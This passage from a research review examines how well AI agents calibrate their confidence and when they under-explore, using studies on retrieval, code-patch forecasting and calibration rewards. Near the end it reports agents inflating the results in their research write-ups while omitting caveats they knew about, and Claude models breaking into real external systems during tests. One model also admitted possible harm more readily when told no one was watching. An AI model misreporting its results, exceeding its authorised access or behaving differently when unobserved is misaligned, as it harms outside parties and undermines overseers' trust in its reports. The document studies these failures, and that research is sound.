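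Language-model agents trained with policy gradients don't usually choose the action with the highest estimated value, so this mechanism doesn't apply to them directly. A deployed agent with fixed weights does resemble the offline learner in that new experience can't correct its weights. But an agent can also underestimate the value of actions. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, for example, it is far too pessimistic about the actions it never takes.

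### When overconfidence comes first

Miscalibration can also cause under-exploration. Suppose an agent that maximizes expected reward can answer a question from memory or retrieve a document first. A right answer earns a reward of 1. Retrieving subtracts 0.2 from the reward but raises the chance of being right to 0.9. The agent has a 0.3 chance of being right from memory but believes the chance is 0.8. It therefore answers from memory, expecting a reward of 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it expects from retrieving, and receives only 0.3 on average.

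| | Chance of being right from memory | Gross value of retrieving | Net value of retrieving |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reality | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| As the agent sees it | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The agent answers from memory and earns 0.3 on average, when retrieving would have earned it 0.7. It would make the same mistake at any retrieval cost between 0.1 and 0.6. It reasons correctly about the cost, and its only error is estimating that it earns 0.8 on average from memory. If it never learns which answers were wrong, it has no reason to lower that estimate.

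Such an agent could mislead an experimenter who varied the price of information. If retrieval were free, the agent would retrieve, because it still expects a gain of 0.1. The price would then seem to explain the shortfall, even though an accurate agent would have retrieved at the original price. A better experiment would keep the price fixed and correct the agent's confidence.

In a similar experiment, Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, recorded three models' answers and stated confidence after zero, one, two and three retrievals. He then replayed the records under a fixed rule: answer if confidence is at least 70%, otherwise retrieve again, and give no answer if confidence is still below 70% after the third retrieval. One replay used the stated confidence, and the other used confidence corrected to match success rates on separate questions.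 Both replays used the same answers and documents, so any difference in results came from the confidence figures.

| Model and question set | Retrievals, stated confidence | Retrievals, corrected confidence | Right answers, stated confidence | Right answers, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 0.07 | 2.44 | 42.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 0.44 | 1.43 | 70.7% | 78.7% |
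| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 0.42 | 1.40 | 60.9% | 75.9% |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 0.26 | 2.92 | 15.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 1.16 | 2.59 | 45.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 1.10 | 2.14 | 41.7% | 38.8% |

Overconfidence reduced retrieval in all six cases. For Mistral on HotpotQA, it also caused under-exploration unless retrieval was too costly. Retrieving once for every question would have raised accuracy from 42.1% to 66.6%, so it would have been worthwhile if each retrieval cost less than about a quarter of the value of a right answer. This gain probably overstates the benefit of a real search, because Chhikara built the retrieved material partly from passages known to support the answer.

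Correcting the confidence did not always improve the results. On MuSiQue, a harder set of questions, Mistral retrieved almost the maximum number of times and then gave no answer to 93% of questions. If it had answered them all after three retrievals, it would have got 54.9% right. The correction failed here partly because Chhikara fitted it to answers given before any retrieval. By the third retrieval, the corrected confidence was less accurate than the stated confidence for all three models. The right correction therefore depends on how much the agent has already explored.

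Chhikara also stresses that even perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't measure the value of another retrieval. Confidence gives the chance that the current answer is right, but the value of retrieving again depends on how much that chance would rise. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* gives the example of asking who will be president of the United States in 2075, where low confidence is appropriate but searching can't help.

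Overconfidence can affect other choices in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that a modest drop in overconfidence led models to make far fewer risky decisions. But a model that searches too little does not necessarily overrate its knowledge. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs, with a web search available. They compared each model's search choices with the best choices in hindsight, which no model could fully match.

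| Model | Searched | Best rate in hindsight | Score | Score if it always searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 61% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 39% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 57% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-OSS was quite good at judging when it needed help but poor at deciding when to search, so improving that judgement alone might not have changed its behaviour much. GPT-5.5 sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated its need for help, and it wasted some searches and missed useful ones.

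They also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed help, and used the predictions to trigger searches. Mistral then searched on 73% of the items, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. On difficult arithmetic, the same approach made Mistral use a calculator more often, but its score fell from 0.51 to 0.43, probably because it used the calculator badly.

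## What measurements of agents' confidence show

If agents are overconfident because they gather too little information, their confidence should become more accurate when they gather more. Few studies were designed to test this, but several measure agents' confidence with more and with less evidence. The extra evidence sometimes improves calibration and sometimes worsens it. When calibration improves, it is often only because the agent has become less confident about everything.

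### Predicting whether a patch will work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software problems that need changes to about four files on average. One agent wrote a code change, or patch, and a second agent using the same model estimated the chance that the patch would work. The second agent could read files, search the code and look through the project history, but it couldn't run anything.

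Some agents made their estimate before starting the task, and others after seeing the finished patch. A third group also saw the patch but had instructions to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

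The agents' average estimates are all far too high. Across all models and versions, the agents estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the attempts that failed. Agents favouring their own work doesn't explain this. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, and both were overconfident in every case.

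Seeing the patch did not reliably improve agents' calibration, even though it gave them more information than the task alone. It raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to 0.42 for GPT, cut it from 0.77 to 0.66 for Gemini and hardly changed it for Claude.

The patch also did not help the agents tell successes from failures. A common measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing. From before the work to after it, AUROC fell from 62% to 58% for GPT, from 53% to 51% for Gemini and from 64% to 55% for Claude. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. The drop in all three models is only weak evidence of a real decline, because they attempted the same 100 tasks.

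Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began because it doubted that anyone could guess the exact name of a setting without outside documentation. After the work, another agent found the patch's logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

The agents' Brier scores were also worse than those of a forecaster who examined nothing but knew each model's success rate and always stated it. That forecaster would score 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the agents' best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

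Another set of agents watched the work in progress and estimated its chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Their confidence fell as they saw more. For Claude, it went from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below the true success rate of 27%. Agents that saw only Claude's finished patches estimated a 61% chance. Both groups judged the same attempts, so the difference comes from the evidence they saw.

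Confidence fell by about as much in attempts that went on to succeed as in those that failed, so the drop was a poor guide to the outcome. GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints because its estimates moved closer to the actual average success rate, but its ability to separate successes from failures stayed at 53%. Only Gemini got better at separating them, rising from 49% to 64%.

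The results for the bug-hunting agents come closest to supporting the proposed explanation. These agents took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, at $0.52 a task instead of $0.23, and each of the three models had its lowest ECE in this version. The extra reading clearly mattered for one patch, which also failed. It was a one-line change meant to add a field to a program's output. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, found that another function would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

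But GPT's average improvement did not come from finding real faults. Bug-hunting lowered its estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 points on patches that didn't. A simple correction fitted to the ordinary estimates brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01 without any more reading, much as Ding and colleagues' correction had done for questions about obscure facts. Bug-hunting lowered the other two models' estimates more on failing patches than on working ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that they found some real faults, although the differences could be due to chance.

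The bug-hunting instruction changed both what the agents looked for and how much they looked, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Giving both kinds of reviewer the same number of steps would separate the two effects. No reviewer could run a test, so the study measures the effect of more reading. It doesn't show what agents would do if they could choose the most informative check.

### Searching for evidence and running code

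The kind of evidence seems to matter a good deal. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools. It could search for answers to factual questions and run code for mathematics problems. They measured overconfidence as each version's average stated confidence on the questions that every version got wrong. The table compares the model without tools to a version trained to use them with reinforcement learning.

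| Questions | Tool | Right answers, without and with tool | Confidence when wrong, without and with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (facts) | Search | 15.5%, 43.1% | 87.9%, 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 18.7%, 27.4% | 85.9%, 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 12.2%, 18.2% | 96.8%, 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 15.7%, 19.8% | 96.8%, 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 63.4%, 77.0% | 97.1%, 89.0% |

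The model was right more often with either search or code, but it was also surer of its mistakes with search and less sure of them with code. Xuan and colleagues conclude that search tools cause severe overconfidence.

That goes a little too far, because confidence in wrong answers is only part of calibration. If the model was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers, its overall overconfidence on NQ fell from about 72 points to 52 when it gained search, because its accuracy rose by 28 points and its confidence by only 7. On HotpotQA, overconfidence rose from 67 points to 69. With code, it fell on all three sets. For the versions trained to use tools, this estimate comes within about 3 points of the ECE in the paper. So on NQ, search improved the model's calibration on average but made its errors harder to spot, which would matter more to a user who relies on low confidence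 as a warning.

This comparison is also limited because it involved a single model with only 3 billion parameters. It used search only for facts and code only for mathematics, so the subject could account for some of the difference. The result also depends on training. When the model could run code but had not been trained to, its confidence in wrong answers on AIME 2024 fell to 91.5%, but its accuracy also fell, from 12.2% to 4.4%, so its overall overconfidence hardly changed.

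Still, Xuan and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the contrast. Faulty code often stops with an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns results that share words with the question, whether or not they answer it. An agent may then be confident just because it searched.

A small calculation shows why the amount of evidence can be a poor guide. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the agent finds a passage that seems to support it. If such passages turn up 95% of the time for right answers and 90% of the time for wrong ones, the passage raises the chance only to 51%. A test that right answers pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time is much more telling, since a pass raises the chance to 70%. Now suppose the agent treats every supporting passage as if it were a passed test:

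| Supporting passages found | Correct probability | Agent's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51% | 70% |
| 2 | 53% | 85% |
| 5 | 57% | 99% |

This agent's overconfidence grows from 19 points after one passage to 42 after five, so it would be better calibrated if it searched less. The table treats the passages as independent. If they all copy one source, the correct probability stays at 51%. Evidence improves calibration only when the agent gives it roughly the right weight, and an agent that overrates its evidence can repeat that error more times in a long search.

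Better sources can improve calibration even if the agent judges them no more carefully. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then tested them on 1,000 factual questions with that copy and with live web search. Switching to web search raised the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 34.8% to 76.2% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.610 to 0.213. ECE also fell for two other models. If the small agent was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 97% with the web, so nearly all of the fall in its ECE came from higher accuracy.

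This fits the claim that poor information leads to miscalibration. But the agents did not choose to explore differently, and the comparison did not involve the price of a search.

In another of the paper's comparisons, information was costly because the researchers trained agents with Gul and colleagues' search penalty. If costly information leads to overconfidence, the penalty should have raised ECE. Across three models and three question sets, ECE was higher than with ordinary training in four cases and lower in five. It rose on every set for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy had dropped by 5 to 11 points. The penalty may have caused harmful under-exploration in that model, but there is little sign of it in the other two.

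### Training the confidence itself

Ordinary training gives an agent no reason to report its confidence accurately, because the reward depends only on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score to the reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores only −0.01. The best strategy is provably to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

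The test used HotpotQA questions that each require two particular paragraphs. The model received eight paragraphs with each question and couldn't search for more. A third of the questions came with both necessary paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. The model trained with the ordinary reward answered 63.0% correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, while the model trained with the calibration reward answered 62.1% correctly, with an ECE of 0.03. On mathematics, the calibration reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

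The HotpotQA result is strong evidence that missing information does not necessarily make a model overconfident. Two-thirds of the questions lacked evidence that the model needed and could not get, but the model still learned to state the right level of confidence on average. It also learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary model, which is the same as guessing.

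Training with the ordinary reward also worsened calibration on six other sets of questions. ECE rose from 0.40 in the untrained model to 0.46, although accuracy barely changed. Training with the calibration reward lowered ECE to 0.21.

Since the models in this study had nothing to look up, it can't show whether calibration training changes exploration. The formula suggests that it could. A calibrated agent with probability p of being right earns p² on average under this reward, instead of p. That changes the value of looking before answering:

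| Chance of being right without looking | Chance after looking | Value of looking, ordinary reward | Value of looking, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The calibration reward makes looking more valuable if the two chances add up to more than 100%, and less valuable if they add up to less. If looking subtracts 0.10 from the reward, an agent facing the hard question in the last row should look under the ordinary reward but not under the calibration reward. Calibration training could therefore discourage exploration on hard tasks while improving the agent's ECE.

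Something similar may have happened when Xuan and colleagues gave the same reward to search agents. Compared with ordinary training, ECE fell in all nine combinations of model and question set, but accuracy also fell in eight. The 3-billion-parameter agent's ECE on NQ dropped from 0.528 to 0.091, while its accuracy dropped from 43.1% to 22.3%. The researchers attribute this to an overlap in the rewards, because a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, the same as a right answer with no confidence. An agent can therefore settle into giving wrong answers with no confidence. The main results don't include the number of searches, so they don't show whether these agents had also stopped searching.

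The paper's own version of the reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. If the reward's two calibration terms have the same weight, β, a calibrated agent with probability p of being right earns p + βp² on average, so looking is always worth more than under the ordinary reward. This version kept the small agent's accuracy on NQ at 45.5%, but the agent's ECE was 0.303, much worse than that of the agent whose accuracy had fallen.

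*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a calibration reward to tasks that take many steps. A 7-billion-parameter agent did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. At each step it chose an action and estimated its chance of eventually completing the task, and training scored that estimate against the final outcome. Across four versions of this training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed 19% to 20% of tasks, about as many as before.

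As Hathidara says, much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, since failures usually take more steps. Always predicting 5.7% would give a Brier score of about 0.054 on those steps, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054 on their own steps.

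The agent did learn something else. Among the 10% of early steps at which it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Some of this better judgement was present at the very first step, before the game had responded to any action, so it can't have come from anything the agent found out during the attempt. Training had taught it which tasks it tends to fail. When it made several attempts at the same task, it got no better at predicting which of them would succeed. (In a second game, TextWorld, it did improve at this during the first few steps.)

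Hathidara did not measure how much the agents explored. When the agent trained on recorded games instead of playing, the entropy of its output fell about sixfold on ALFWorld, yet its confidence predicted success better. If varied behaviour and informative confidence rose and fell together, its confidence should have become less informative. But this training also rewarded the agent for copying the recorded actions, which would reduce variety anyway. The results come mostly from one model in text games, with a single training run for each version in live play.

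Calibration can improve after an agent has finished its work. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, recorded agents' runs, measured the probability the underlying model assigned to its own words at each step, and fitted a simple formula that turns these measurements into a probability of success. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.454 for the agents' stated confidence to 0.102 for the formula's estimates. On HLE, which is even harder, it fell from 0.656 to 0.031.

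The agents had gathered the same information in both cases, so under-exploration can't explain the part of the error that the formula removed. On HLE, the formula separated successes from failures only slightly better than the stated confidence did (64% against 61%). Most of the gain there came from lowering confidence overall, and more exploration might still have improved the separation.

### Long projects and deployed agents

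Agents on longer projects sometimes overstate their results even when they have the information to judge them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new training method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method, and Fable's brought no improvement. Both agents' write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

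Part of the inflation came from running more experiments. The agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method look good by luck, as in the optimizer's curse. An agent that didn't know this would become overconfident, but transcripts show that both agents recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was deliberate. Either way, another experiment wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the agents left out something they already knew.

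A failure to use evidence also played a part in four security incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. During tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems after their instructions had told them that they had no internet access. A configuration error had in fact connected them. The models differed in how much they investigated:

- Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.
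- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and almost never tested that assumption.

Only the last of these looks like under-exploration. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so it probably would have gained from checking. Mythos 5 had the evidence and explained it away, and the research model looked hard and misread what it found. (Anthropic has not yet examined the fourth incident, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.)

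The assessment also bears on how researchers measure confidence. Anthropic first reported, based on statements in the models' reasoning, that the models believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on those statements. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Most of the studies above also treat an agent's stated probability as its actual confidence, though a model might state a different probability to a different audience.

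All of this evidence comes from benchmarks and tests. The main figures from deployment are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 21% of its stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

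Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent can also ask more often on hard tasks and still ask far too little. Suppose it should ask on 10% of simple tasks and 60% of complex ones, but asks on 5% and 12%. It asks more than twice as often on complex tasks, yet misses four-fifths of the complex tasks on which it should have asked. The questions also don't necessarily reflect the agent's own doubts, because Anthropic trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous, and product features can prompt it to stop.

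The Claude Code figures don't include stated confidence, and Anthropic did not match the stops to whether each task succeeded, so the figures can't show whether deployed agents are overconfident or whether looking further would help. To find out, researchers would need the agent's stated probability that its work is correct before it hands the work over, a record of what it had checked by then, and a way to tell whether the work was in fact correct. Benchmarks have hidden tests for this, but users' own projects seldom do.
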